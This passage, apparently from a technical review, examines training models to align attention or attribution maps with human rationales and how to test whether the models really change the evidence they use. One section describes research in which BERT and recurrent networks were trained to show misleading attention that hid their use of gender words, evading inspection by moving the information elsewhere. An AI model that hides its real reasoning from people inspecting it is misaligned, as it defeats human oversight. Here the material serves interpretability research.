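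Rationales did better than random words against the planted shortcut. With labels alone, BERT scored 0.55 on unaltered reviews. Rationales raised this to 0.83 with squared error, while random words gave 0.57. The random words never included exclamation or question marks, so both versions discouraged attention to the shortcut. Unless the difference was due to chance, it must have come from the other words the models learned to use. Chance is difficult to assess because the paper reports a standard deviation of zero for all these BERT scores on unaltered reviews, which is hard to believe for three runs.

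However, rationales did not stop the model from relying on the shortcut. When the punctuation was reversed, BERT with rationales and squared error scored 0.01, barely above the zero for labels alone. It had learned to recognise sentiment when the punctuation was uninformative, but it still followed the punctuation when there was a pattern to follow. When only 25 percent of training reviews contained the shortcut, the reversed score was 0.27 with rationales, 0.09 with random words and 0.07 with labels alone.

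With labels alone, DeBERTa relied less on the shortcut, scoring 0.88 on unaltered reviews at the 75 percent level. With absolute error, it scored 0.37 on reversed reviews with rationales and 0.20 with random words, but the standard deviation for rationales was 0.24. DeBERTa's squared-error results are identical for rationales and random words at every level of the shortcut, probably because of a copying error, so they cannot be used to compare the two.

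Herrewijnen and colleagues also used SHAP, an attribution method that estimates each word's contribution by removing words in many combinations. They measured how often a rationale word ranked above a non-rationale word, with 0.5 as chance. On short film-review snippets, training with the Kullback–Leibler divergence raised this score for BERT's attention from 0.49 to 0.83, but the SHAP score fell from 0.64 to 0.61. Ferreira and colleagues (2025) found similar results with other attribution methods.

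The model may have changed in ways that the SHAP result does not show. In the experiment with the 75 percent shortcut, rationales and squared error improved BERT's F1 on unaltered reviews by 0.28, yet the SHAP score rose only from 0.54 to 0.55. Either SHAP missed the change or the model began to rely on useful words that annotators had not highlighted.

### A control protocol

A new project should train at least these versions, using the same examples, number of training steps and starting network:

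1. Labels only.
2. Labels with the correct expert maps.
3. Labels with shuffled maps, using a new pairing on every pass.
4. Labels with random maps that mark as much of each input as the expert did.
5. Labels with one average map for the whole dataset, if the inputs share a layout, as chest X-rays do.
6. Labels with an ordinary regulariser that needs no maps, such as a weight penalty or the zero-answer loss.

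Inverted maps are a useful extra control but should not be the only one. They can make a model perform worse by highlighting misleading evidence, even if correct maps are no better than labels alone. For text, random words are easier to use than shuffled rationales, which may point to positions that do not exist in a shorter document.

Each control should have its own search for λ, with the same number of trials and the same validation data as the model trained on expert maps. If developers try 20 values of λ with expert maps and reuse the best one for random maps, the comparison favours the expert maps. The labels-only model should get as many trials for settings such as the learning rate. Herrewijnen and colleagues list one tuned λ for each model, loss and training set, with no separate values for rationales and random words, so it is unclear whether they tuned the two equally.

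The number of runs depends on how much the results vary. If accuracy has a standard deviation of $s$ between random seeds, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. For a difference of $d$ to be at least twice its standard error,

$$n \ge \frac{8s^2}{d^2}.$$

With a standard deviation of 2 points, a 2-point difference needs 8 runs of each version to reach this threshold, and a 1-point difference needs 32. Even then, a real difference of either size would fall short about half the time. Using the same seeds for every version can reduce the number of runs needed, because some of the random variation cancels out.

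Developers should report each version's accuracy on training data, ordinary test data and shifted test data. The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern of results on the shifted data, assuming the differences are larger than the variation between runs.

| Result on shifted data | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Expert maps beat every other version | The marks on individual inputs help |
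| Expert, shuffled and average maps tie, and beat random maps | The usual location helps, so one general map is enough |
| Expert, shuffled and random maps tie, and beat labels only | The gain is regularisation |
| The ordinary regulariser matches expert maps | The annotations are not worth buying for accuracy |
| Expert maps tie with labels only, and random maps do worse | Random maps do harm, and expert maps bring no gain |
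| Every penalty helps, but training and ordinary test accuracy fall | The model is forgetting common answers |

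## Testing whether the model uses different evidence

A model's attention maps can match an expert's while its answers still depend on the evidence it used before alignment. In a transformer, this can happen if training changes only the layer that the alignment loss measures.

In the hypothetical two-layer network used earlier to explain attention rollout, the lung patch takes in information from the corner marker before the classification token attends to the lung patch. An alignment loss on the second layer can raise the token's attention on the lung from 0.9 to 1, which makes that layer's map perfect. But the lung patch still contains information from the marker, so the classifier can keep using it. Rollout would now give the lung 0.30 and the marker 0.20, close to the earlier 0.27 and 0.23, because the first layer has not changed.

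### Training attention to mislead

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, produced misleading attention on purpose. They picked words that a classifier needed and penalised attention to them:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i\Big)$$

where $I$ contains the chosen words and $\alpha_i$ is the attention on word $i$. A developer who wanted a classifier to ignore gender might use the same loss in good faith.

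One task was to tell physicians from surgeons in short biographies, using data in which gender helped to predict the answer. Another was to identify a person's gender, with labels that depended only on the pronouns. In a third, the classifier judged the sentiment of a film review followed by an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, and the penalty covered the whole review. The table gives BERT's results in percent, with attention averaged over heads. For the last column, Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT with the chosen words removed or anonymized.

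| Task | Accuracy, no penalty | Attention on chosen words | Accuracy with penalty | Attention on chosen words | Accuracy without the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 97.2 | 13.9 | 97.2 | 0.01 | 95.0 |
| Gender | 100 | 80.8 | 99.9 | under 0.001 | 72.8 |
| Sentiment | 90.8 | 59.0 | 90.9 | under 0.01 | 50.4 |

The gender and sentiment results are the most convincing, because BERT could not have reached those accuracies without the chosen words. Smaller networks lost more accuracy under the same penalty. On the sentiment task, a recurrent network's accuracy fell from 76.9 to 60.6 percent.

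Pruthi and colleagues found two workarounds. The recurrent network passed information from the pronouns to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When they set its attention on the pronouns to zero after training, it still identified gender correctly more than 99 percent of the time. A simpler network could not pass information between words, so it made the pronouns' vectors larger. Each word contributes its attention weight times its vector, so a vector 50 times as long makes up for a weight that falls from 0.5 to 0.01. On tasks such as copying or reversing a sequence, networks that differed only in their random starting weights found different workarounds, so a check designed to catch one could miss another.

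They also showed three graduate students the attention maps of recurrent networks that used gender to predict occupation. The students thought gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention and none when they saw manipulated attention, although the networks were about equally accurate. Three people is a very small sample, but nothing in the manipulated maps could have shown them that the networks used gender.

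### Guided and non-guided attributions

Deliberate deception shows only what is possible, since researchers who use an alignment loss usually want the model to rely on the rationale. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024, presented at COLING 2025), Ferreira, Titov and Aziz tested whether ordinary alignment training has the same problem.

They trained a RoBERTa-based language model on 6,920 sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), with rationales that an automatic rule derived from existing annotations. They tested it on longer film reviews and on reviews of products and businesses. The alignment loss was the mean absolute error between the rationale and one of three guided attributions: top-layer attention, attention rollout or input times gradient. Top-layer attention reflects only the last layer, while the other two reflect the whole network.

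Two methods, ALTI and DecompX, served only as checks. ALTI estimates how much each word contributes to each layer's output, then combines the layers much as rollout does. DecompX splits every vector into the parts that came from each input word and carries them through the network. One version of DecompX continues through the classifier head, the final step that turns the vectors into a label.

Joint training, the usual approach, adds the alignment loss to the task loss with a fixed λ, here 1. Ferreira and colleagues also used constrained training, which makes a good match with the rationales compulsory:

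$$\min_\theta L_{\text{task}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{align}}\le b.$$

They set the bound $b$ close to the lowest alignment loss they could reach when they ignored classification altogether.

The table shows how often, in percent, each method ranked a rationale word above another word. Chance is 50. The last column is the F1 score on IMDB film reviews, which were not in the training data. Every figure is an average over 15 runs.

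| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input times gradient | ALTI | DecompX with classifier head | IMDB F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 91.2 |
| Joint, top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 91.9 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 91.9 |
| Joint, input times gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 91.3 |
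| Constrained, top-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 90.7 |
| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 89.2 |
| Constrained, input times gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 83.4 |

Joint training on top-layer attention more than doubled the attention map's agreement with the rationales, but the DecompX score hardly changed. A layer-by-layer comparison showed that agreement had improved only in the top layer. The ALTI score rose by 5.5 points, but forcing an even closer match in the top layer did not raise the DecompX score at all.

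Constrained training on rollout improved agreement on every method. To lower the loss, training had to change the attention in earlier layers too, where information from other words enters the rationale words. Joint training had not achieved this because λ was too low. At λ = 1, the rollout loss was 0.064, about twice the minimum of 0.032. At λ = 100, the rollout loss approached the minimum, but the classification loss rose.

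The closer match came with lower accuracy. With constrained rollout, F1 fell from 91.2 to 89.2 on IMDB and from 94.4 to 91.1 on test sentences from the training dataset. With input times gradient, F1 on long film reviews fell from 91.0 to 75.8, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The rationales may be partly responsible, since an automatic rule produced them and they could easily omit useful words. The experiment therefore shows that relying on these rationales reduced accuracy, but relying on better ones might not.

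Joint training on top-layer attention raised average F1 on all four unfamiliar datasets, mostly by less than a point. Much of the improvement came from avoiding occasional bad runs. Neither accuracy nor agreement with rationales on the original data predicted which models would do best on unfamiliar reviews.

A follow-up, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025), tested attention losses on 14 tasks. The losses raised average F1 on six tasks for BERT, seven for Pythia, eight for ModernBERT and six for GPT-Neo. These counts are rough, with three runs per setting, but they give little reason to expect a benefit on a new task. The losses also did not reliably make models from different runs agree more on individual examples.

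DecompX also does not establish what a model relies on. Ferreira and colleagues tested their attribution methods by deleting words, and DecompX and ALTI did best, but the test covered only the model trained without rationales. A method that is accurate for an ordinary model may be less accurate after an alignment loss has changed the network.

### Checking the gradient around each image

Gradient penalties leave a different gap, because training can simply flatten the gradient around the marker's usual brightness. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalise the largest gradient they can find around each training image:

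$$\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|_2$$

where $m$ marks the irrelevant pixels, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\xi$ is a change to those pixels no larger than $\epsilon$. If the output rises steeply between a dim marker and a bright one, the penalty can catch the slope even when the original image lies on the flat part.

An exact search is too slow for realistic networks, so the method samples some changes at random, searches for bad ones, or calculates an upper bound. Ghitu and colleagues report 20 percent fewer test errors than the best earlier methods. The size of $\epsilon$ matters, because a search that covers only slight changes in brightness can miss what happens when the marker disappears.

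### Changing the evidence

The covering and pasting checks that can reveal a shortcut before a correction also provide a more direct test after it. The table gives invented probabilities of pneumonia for the classifier in the corner-marker example. It compares a correction that changes only the map with one that makes the classifier use the lungs.

| Input | Before correction | Only the map changes | The evidence changes |
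|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, marker visible | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Same image, marker covered | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Same image, equal area elsewhere covered | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Same image, only the lungs visible | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Same image, only the marker visible | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Healthy, no marker | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Healthy, marker pasted in | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
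| Healthy, plain square pasted in | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Before correction, covering the marker lowers the predicted probability by 0.80, while covering an equal area elsewhere lowers it by 0.01. After the superficial correction, covering the marker still lowers the probability by 0.77. After the real correction, the drop is 0.01, and the model can answer confidently from the lungs alone. Pasting the marker into the healthy image leads to the same conclusion.

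Covering and pasting can give different results when an image contains two pieces of evidence that are each sufficient. Suppose the classifier starts with a score of −3, adds 6 for diseased lungs and adds 6 for the marker. An image with both has a score of 9, or a probability of 0.9999. Covering the marker lowers the score to 3, but the probability is still 0.95, so the marker seems not to matter. Pasting the marker into a healthy image, however, raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.95. Recording raw scores as well as probabilities reveals the marker's effect in both tests, because the score changes by 6 each time.

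### What deletion tests can miss

In *CanopyFormer*, Fernando, Ginige and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to outline forest in aerial photographs, using a loss that pulled its attention towards the correct forest mask. The share of the forest covered by strong attention rose from 3 to 75 percent. Segmentation accuracy, measured by Dice overlap, fell slightly, from 0.874 to 0.858.

They then divided each test image into 64 patches and replaced a quarter of them with the image's mean colour or a blurred copy. Replacing the most-attended patches lowered the total predicted probability of forest by 12.1 percent, while replacing random patches lowered it by 33.0 percent. The attention map had become about 22 times better at covering the forest, but it did not identify the patches that mattered most to the prediction. The map came from the network's final stage, so the loss did not directly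 constrain attention in the three earlier stages.

Fernando and colleagues suggest that the map covers the interior of the forest, where neighbouring patches contain much the same evidence. The arrangement of the replaced patches may also matter, because the sixteen random patches are scattered across the image, while the most-attended ones probably lie together. Replacing the patches that contained the most forest had less effect than replacing random ones, which is strange if the test measures only the loss of evidence. Random patches in clusters of similar shape would make a better control. The experiment used only one trained model of each kind.

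*CAMAL* reports a more favourable result. Its researchers removed pixels in the order given by each model's own map and summed the model's confidence over the whole process. The total was 39 percent lower for models supervised with segmentation masks than for models supervised with rougher maps from CLIP. When they started with a blank image and restored the most important pixels first, the total was 35.3 percent higher. The advantages over models with no attention supervision were similar.

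These results show that the maps became better guides to what the models used, but not that the models began to use different evidence. If a classifier has always relied on the animal in a photograph, it will do better on this test once its map moves from the background to the animal. A test for a change in the classifier would need to remove the same pixels, such as those in the segmentation mask, from both models' inputs.

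Deletion results may also not hold in another setting. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) compared attention with the effect of interventions in a system that detects fake speech. The correlation was 0.62 in one test setting and −0.28 (not statistically significant) in another. The attention maps were equally stable in both, so consistency between runs did not reveal the problem.

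### Showing one piece of evidence at a time

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, ran a broader set of tests on pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. The shortcut was a coloured square, the type of background or a tint over the whole image. It matched the correct class in 50, 80 or 95 percent of the training images. To measure reliance, they tested each network on the clothing alone and the shortcut alone, then subtracted its accuracy on the shortcut from its accuracy on the clothing.

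When networks were trained with each of the four VisFIS losses separately, the sufficiency loss had the clearest effect on which evidence they used. This loss trains the network to classify the clothing on a plain background. With the shortcut made random at test time, it raised average accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The two losses that act on attribution maps raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points. None of the losses worked reliably against the tint, which a mask cannot separate from the clothing.

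Part of the sufficiency loss's advantage comes from the design of the reliance test, whose clothing-only images have the same plain background as the loss's training images. The gain with random shortcuts is stronger evidence because those images look normal. That gain is still a best case, since Dembinsky and colleagues picked the λ that gave the highest accuracy on those same images.

The shape of a removed region can also leak the answer. If an experimenter blanks out a shoe along its exact outline, the hole still shows that it was a shoe. Dembinsky and colleagues use a loss that trains networks to be uncertain when the clothing is hidden, and they cover the clothing with a circle to avoid this problem. In text, deleting words leaves broken sentences, which may be why some models become more confident when only the rationale remains. Eilertsen and colleagues attribute this effect in SRA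 to fewer distractions, but the broken sentences could also contribute.

Scores on ranked-pixel tests can get worse after a successful correction. When a coloured square matched the class 95 percent of the time, training on all four losses improved accuracy with random shortcuts, made the network rely more on the clothing and moved the maps towards it, but the deletion-based faithfulness score fell. The uncorrected network's maps had been faithful because they highlighted the square it relied on. Training apparently shifted the maps further towards the clothing than it shifted the network's reliance. A faithfulness score is therefore a poor measure of whether a network uses appropriate evidence.

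### Planting a shortcut

Transplant tests are easiest to interpret when researchers know exactly what the shortcut is. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes adding a tag to half of the chest X-rays labelled with an enlarged heart. Because the tag is artificial, researchers can add it to any image or leave it out without disturbing the anatomy. A real marker is harder to move because pasting it in may leave a visible edge, cover useful evidence or bring along image noise from its source hospital. Researchers can get a baseline for the first two problems by pasting in a harmless object of the same size, as in the invented example. For the third, they can paste in a blank corner of an image from the source hospital.

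A planted shortcut can also test attribution methods. Friedrich and colleagues measured how strongly three of them highlighted the grey squares in Decoy MNIST. All figures in the table are percentages, and a lower attribution score means less weight on the square. RRR trains on input gradients, while RRR-G and HINT train on Grad-CAM.

| Training | Test accuracy | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
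|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| RRR | 98.8 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| RRR-G | 97.4 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 |

Each RRR version scored best on the explanation method that guided its training, but scores on the other two methods also improved, so the change was not limited to the guided map. RRR matched the accuracy of a network trained without squares, yet LIME still gave the squares about a third of the weight. With HINT, accuracy recovered while Grad-CAM highlighted the squares more than before. A non-guided map that still shows the shortcut may therefore be wrong, but it is a reason to test the model further.

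Agreement among several methods can mislead too if the methods work in similar ways. Dembinsky and colleagues trained models with gradient-based attribution losses and found that other gradient-based maps improved along with the one the loss targeted. Maps from methods that cover or remove parts of the image, including LIME and SHAP, improved less. A useful comparison therefore includes at least one method from each group.

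*Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a way to calibrate attribution methods before using them. The study added a coloured block to different shares of the training images and trained a separate classifier for each share. As the classifiers relied more on the block, their accuracy on clean images fell. A good attribution method should give less weight to the real content of the images when a classifier relies more on the block.

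## Testing robustness when the data shift

Covering a marker in an image, or pasting one in, shows whether a model uses it. Developers also need a test on shifted data to find out how accurate the model will be at a hospital where the marker no longer correlates with the disease.

### Building a shifted test

To build a shifted test, researchers choose a shortcut they can label in every image, such as the hospital an X-ray came from. They set how often the shortcut agrees with the diagnosis in training, then reverse the association in the test set. Viviano and colleagues did this for enlarged hearts, using X-rays from the NIH and the PadChest collection. In training, 90 percent of the patients with enlarged hearts came from PadChest and 90 percent of the others came from the NIH. In the test set, these proportions were reversed. Each set had equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and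 equal numbers from each source, so only the pairing of source and diagnosis changed.

A simple model shows what the comparison measures. Suppose a classifier follows the hospital on a share $s$ of the images. On the rest it looks at the heart and is right with probability $a$. If the hospital agrees with the diagnosis in a share $\rho$ of images, its accuracy is

$$s\rho + (1-s)a.$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $a = 0.8$, accuracy is 85 percent when $\rho = 0.9$, as in training, and 45 percent when $\rho = 0.1$. The 40-point gap equals $s(0.9-0.1)$, so it does not depend on $a$. A large gap between the two tests suggests that the model relies on the shortcut, whereas a low score on the shifted test alone could mean that the task is hard.

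Researchers should also train and test the network on a version of the data in which the shortcut is not associated with the label. This shows how well the network can perform using the real evidence, and whether a correction harms performance when it isn't needed.

### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy depends on how common each kind of image is in the test set. Worst-group accuracy, the measure in the earlier Waterbirds comparison, removes this dependence. It is the lowest accuracy in any group, usually with one group for each combination of label and shortcut, as in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019):

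$$A_{\text{worst}}=\min_g A_g.$$

Dividing the images by diagnosis and by whether they have the corner marker gives four groups. Suppose a classifier is right on 98 percent of pneumonia images with the marker and 97 percent of healthy images without it, but only 40 percent of pneumonia images without it and 45 percent of healthy images with it. If the first two groups each make up 45 percent of the test set and the other two 5 percent each, average accuracy is 92 percent, while worst-group accuracy is 40 percent.

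Average accuracy on any mix of groups is $\sum_g w_g A_g$, where the shares $w_g$ add up to one, so it can never fall below the worst group's accuracy. In the example, average accuracy is therefore at least 40 percent at any hospital that differs only in how common the four groups are. It could be lower if the images within a group also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the smallest groups of Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy fell considerably for most of the existing methods it tested.

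The Waterbirds validation and test sets split each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021). A classifier that used only the background would average 50 percent accuracy on the test set and score zero on two of the four combinations of bird and background. In the standard training set, only 56 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land.

Small test groups make worst-group accuracy noisy. If a group has 50 images and the model's true accuracy on such images is 80 percent, the standard error is 5.7 points. Taking the minimum also favors whichever group scored low by chance in a given run. For one skin-lesion classifier, *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) reports 69.6 percent when each group's accuracy is averaged over three runs before taking the lowest, and 67.5 percent when the lowest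 group accuracy is taken in each run and then averaged.

### Crosses and X-rays

Viviano and colleagues initially expected models with better maps to also do better under a shift. They compared ordinary training with the masked training, ActDiff, GradMask and RRR described earlier. They also tried an adversarial method, in which a second network predicts from the classifier's activations whether an image was masked, and the classifier learns to make that prediction impossible.

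They scored each map by keeping as many of its highest-scoring pixels as the mask contains, then dividing the area shared with the mask by the total area the two cover. They did this for maps from input gradients, a related gradient method and occlusion, which covers one square of the image at a time. GradMask and RRR train on input gradients, so occlusion checks both with a method that wasn't used to guide their training.

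Across runs, networks whose maps overlapped more with the synthetic crosses generally had higher AUCs. On real X-rays, this relationship disappeared.

For enlarged hearts, the mask was a circle that hid the edges of the image, because earlier networks had relied on patients' shoulders to identify the hospital. The mask therefore contained little expert knowledge. The table gives averages over ten runs, and its last column shows results for networks trained and tested without the hospital shortcut.

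| Training | AUC, shifted test | Overlap, gradients | Overlap, occlusion | AUC, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.93 |

Masked training had the highest AUC, although its map hardly changed. ActDiff and GradMask improved both the AUC and the map. The AUC gains are small, at most about twice their standard errors, and no method came close to the 0.93 that ordinary training reached without the shortcut.

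The pneumonia task used a different shortcut, the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the chest. In training, 90 percent of the pneumonia cases came from one view, and in the test set 90 percent came from the other. Here the masks were boxes that experts had drawn around possible pneumonia.

| Training | AUC, shifted test | Overlap, gradients | Overlap, occlusion | AUC, no shortcut |
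|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Masked | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| RRR | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

An AUC of 0.20 means the ordinary network usually ranked healthy patients above sick ones, because it relied on the view. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, but its map was worse. GradMask had the best gradient map, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. Its map was also no better than the ordinary network's when measured by occlusion, so even the improvement in the map may be limited to the attribution that training guided.

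All the maps for pneumonia were poor. If a mask covers a share $m$ of the image, a map that highlights pixels at random has an expected overlap of about $m/(2-m)$. This is 0.05 for boxes that cover a tenth of the image, not far below most of the scores in the table. The experiment shows that accuracy can improve a great deal without a good map, but it gives less evidence about what happens when a map becomes very accurate.

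When the data contained no shortcut, no method raised AUC by more than 0.01 over ordinary training, and several lowered it. ActDiff reduced AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 on hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 on pneumonia. Masked training fell to chance on pneumonia. One possible explanation is that training shuffled healthy X-rays completely, because they contain no pneumonia to put a box around. The network could then have learned to recognise shuffled images instead of disease.

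### Why the maps and the accuracy came apart

Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not be confined to one part of the image. Their average images for the two views differ across the lungs, shoulders and torso. A box around the pneumonia removes the shoulders but leaves the differences in the lungs, which the network can still use to identify the view.

Convolutional networks also apply each learned filter across the whole image. A filter that responds to a texture inside the mask will respond to the same texture in the shoulder. A network can therefore highlight the shoulder at test time even if masking hid the shoulder in every training image. This would explain how masked training could improve accuracy on hearts but leave the map almost unchanged.

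The pneumonia result for ActDiff is also puzzling because, when Viviano and colleagues widened their search for λ, they chose a value of about one in a trillion, yet AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. They suspect that even tiny values regularise the network strongly because the boxes are small. Other differences in training seem a more likely explanation. The learning rate was nearly 600 times lower than in ordinary training, and ActDiff also passes shuffled images through the network, which may change how it normalises its activations. The result still shows that accuracy can rise while the map gets worse, but it is weak evidence for the ActDiff penalty.

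The paper lists several limitations. The datasets were small (5,542 training images for hearts and 2,696 for pneumonia), the shifts were large, and all the real images were medical. Methods that don't rely on masks might show a closer link between maps and accuracy.

### Choosing settings before the shift is known

In the main experiments, the validation images had the same reversed association as the test images. Viviano and colleagues could therefore use these images to choose the λ and stopping point that worked best under the shift they were testing, but a hospital that buys a classifier rarely has such data.

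They repeated the experiment with validation images that had the same association as the training images, and fixed λ at 1 because they could no longer use the validation set to choose a good value. On pneumonia, ActDiff's AUC fell to 0.33 on the shifted test, below the 0.37 of ordinary training. On the heart task, masked training reached 0.78 and GradMask 0.74, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training. But masked training had the lowest AUC on the validation images, so a developer who chose a model by validation AUC would have rejected the one that did best after the shift.

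Viviano and colleagues recommend taking validation data from a different environment from the training data, where many background details are likely to differ. Developers don't need to know which ones. By the same logic, the final test data should come from a third source, so that developers don't tune the model to the same shift they test it on.

Worst-group accuracy raises the same problem. *Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, the 2025 paper that altered the Waterbirds species, follows the common practice of choosing settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images. This practice requires shortcut labels for those images, even if the training method needs none.

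### Later tests on photographs and skin lesions

Some later findings on medical images are consistent with those of Viviano and colleagues. *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports that methods that restrict a network to abnormal regions, including RRR, did no better than ordinary training.

Results on photographs have been more favourable. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used the version of Waterbirds with no exceptions in training. Their loss rewards a network for the share of its positive attribution that falls inside a box around the bird:

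$$L_{\text{align}}=-\frac{\sum_i e_i\,m_i^{+}}{\sum_i m_i^{+}}$$

where $e_i$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside it, and $m_i^{+}$ is the positive part of the attribution at pixel $i$. With boxes for a random 1 percent of the training pictures, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4 to 56.1 percent over four runs, and overall accuracy from 68.7 to 71.2.

Rao and colleagues then trained networks to name the background instead of the bird and rewarded attribution outside the box around the bird. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.6 to 62.8 percent. A general shift of attribution towards the middle of the picture could not explain both gains, so the location of the boxes probably mattered. Still, the 56.1 percent accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land is only slightly better than chance.

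When training and test photographs were alike, better maps usually came with lower accuracy. A person in a picture makes a bicycle more likely, and that clue still works when the test pictures come from the same collection. Penalising a model for using it makes the task harder without any compensating benefit.

Heo and colleagues tested a method that changes the irrelevant pixels instead of penalising the gradient. During training, it searches for the changes that do the most damage and trains the network to answer correctly anyway:

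$$L=\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\max_{|\xi_i|\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+m\odot\xi),y\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the task loss, $m$ marks the irrelevant pixels, $\kappa$ limits the change $\xi_i$ to each one, and $\alpha$ sets how much the altered images count. Like the search that Ghitu and colleagues use, it looks beyond the gradient at the training image itself. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

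| Training | Decoy digits | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| RRR | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| CDEP | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Harmful changes | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Harmful changes and RRR | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The decoy digits were harder than the usual version because the decoy filled half of each image and swapped sides with the digit at random. With so many irrelevant pixels, the search misses many harmful combinations, which may be why adding RRR helped so much. For the plant leaves, Heo and colleagues had no images from outside the laboratory, so they replaced the background with its average colour. That test shows whether a network can work without the background, but not how it would perform in a field.

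The skin-lesion results also show a weakness of worst-group accuracy as a measure. RRR raised accuracy on benign lesions without a coloured patch from 55.9 to 67.1 percent, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6 to 63.2 percent. Worst-group accuracy improved even though the network missed more cancers. A network that simply answered "benign" more often could produce the same pattern. Reporting every group separately, along with a measure such as AUC that does not depend on the cut-off, would help distinguish this from a real correction.

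A gain on shifted data may also have little to do with what the mask shows. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) tested image classifiers on four collections of photographs. Training that pulled their maps towards a greyscale copy of each picture gave better results than training with no target map, although brightness is a poor guide to which object matters. Masks that the system learned during training did better still. The shuffled and random controls described earlier are therefore just as necessary when the data shift.

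### Two ways to tune a vision transformer

Knights took a vision transformer already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and tuned it on free-viewing maps, which recorded mouse movements as a stand-in for eye tracking. The tuning updated only the attention layers, about a third of the network's parameters, and used attention rollout as the model's attention map.

After tuning, the network's attention became more human-like in ways the loss did not explicitly reward. People attend more closely to small objects than to large ones, with average densities of 0.37 and 0.34 on the scale Knights used. The network slightly favoured large objects before tuning (0.27 against 0.26) and small ones afterwards (0.30 against 0.29). The change was reliable over 3,068 images, but very small.

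Tuning did not change accuracy. The ImageNet results were 222 times as likely if the tuned and original networks were equally accurate as if their accuracy differed. The figure was 243 for ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise, snow and other damage to the pictures. The lack of a gain on ObjectNet matters more, because a network that had stopped relying on background should have done better on its photographs, which show objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

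The training objective partly explains why accuracy stayed the same. Besides the alignment loss, it penalised any change in the classification token's final vector, which the network uses to compute its answer. The last step, from vector to label, was frozen. This setup protects what the network has already learned, but it also discourages training from correcting mistakes. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether human attention could make a network more robust.

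*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) reports a very different result with a similar transformer. A language model listed visible features of each class, such as a bird's wings or long beak, and a segmentation system located them in 1,500 ImageNet pictures. Training raised the network's attribution on these features and lowered it elsewhere. A further loss term favoured the class that the network already predicted, but did not constrain the network's internal vectors. The work builds on *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022), which used masks of whole objects. The table gives accuracy in percent. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that ordinary ImageNet networks tend to misclassify.

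| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 81.5 | 16.1 | 35.1 |
| Whole-object masks | 80.3 | 24.1 | 41.7 |
| Masks of class features | 82.6 | 26.1 | 42.3 |

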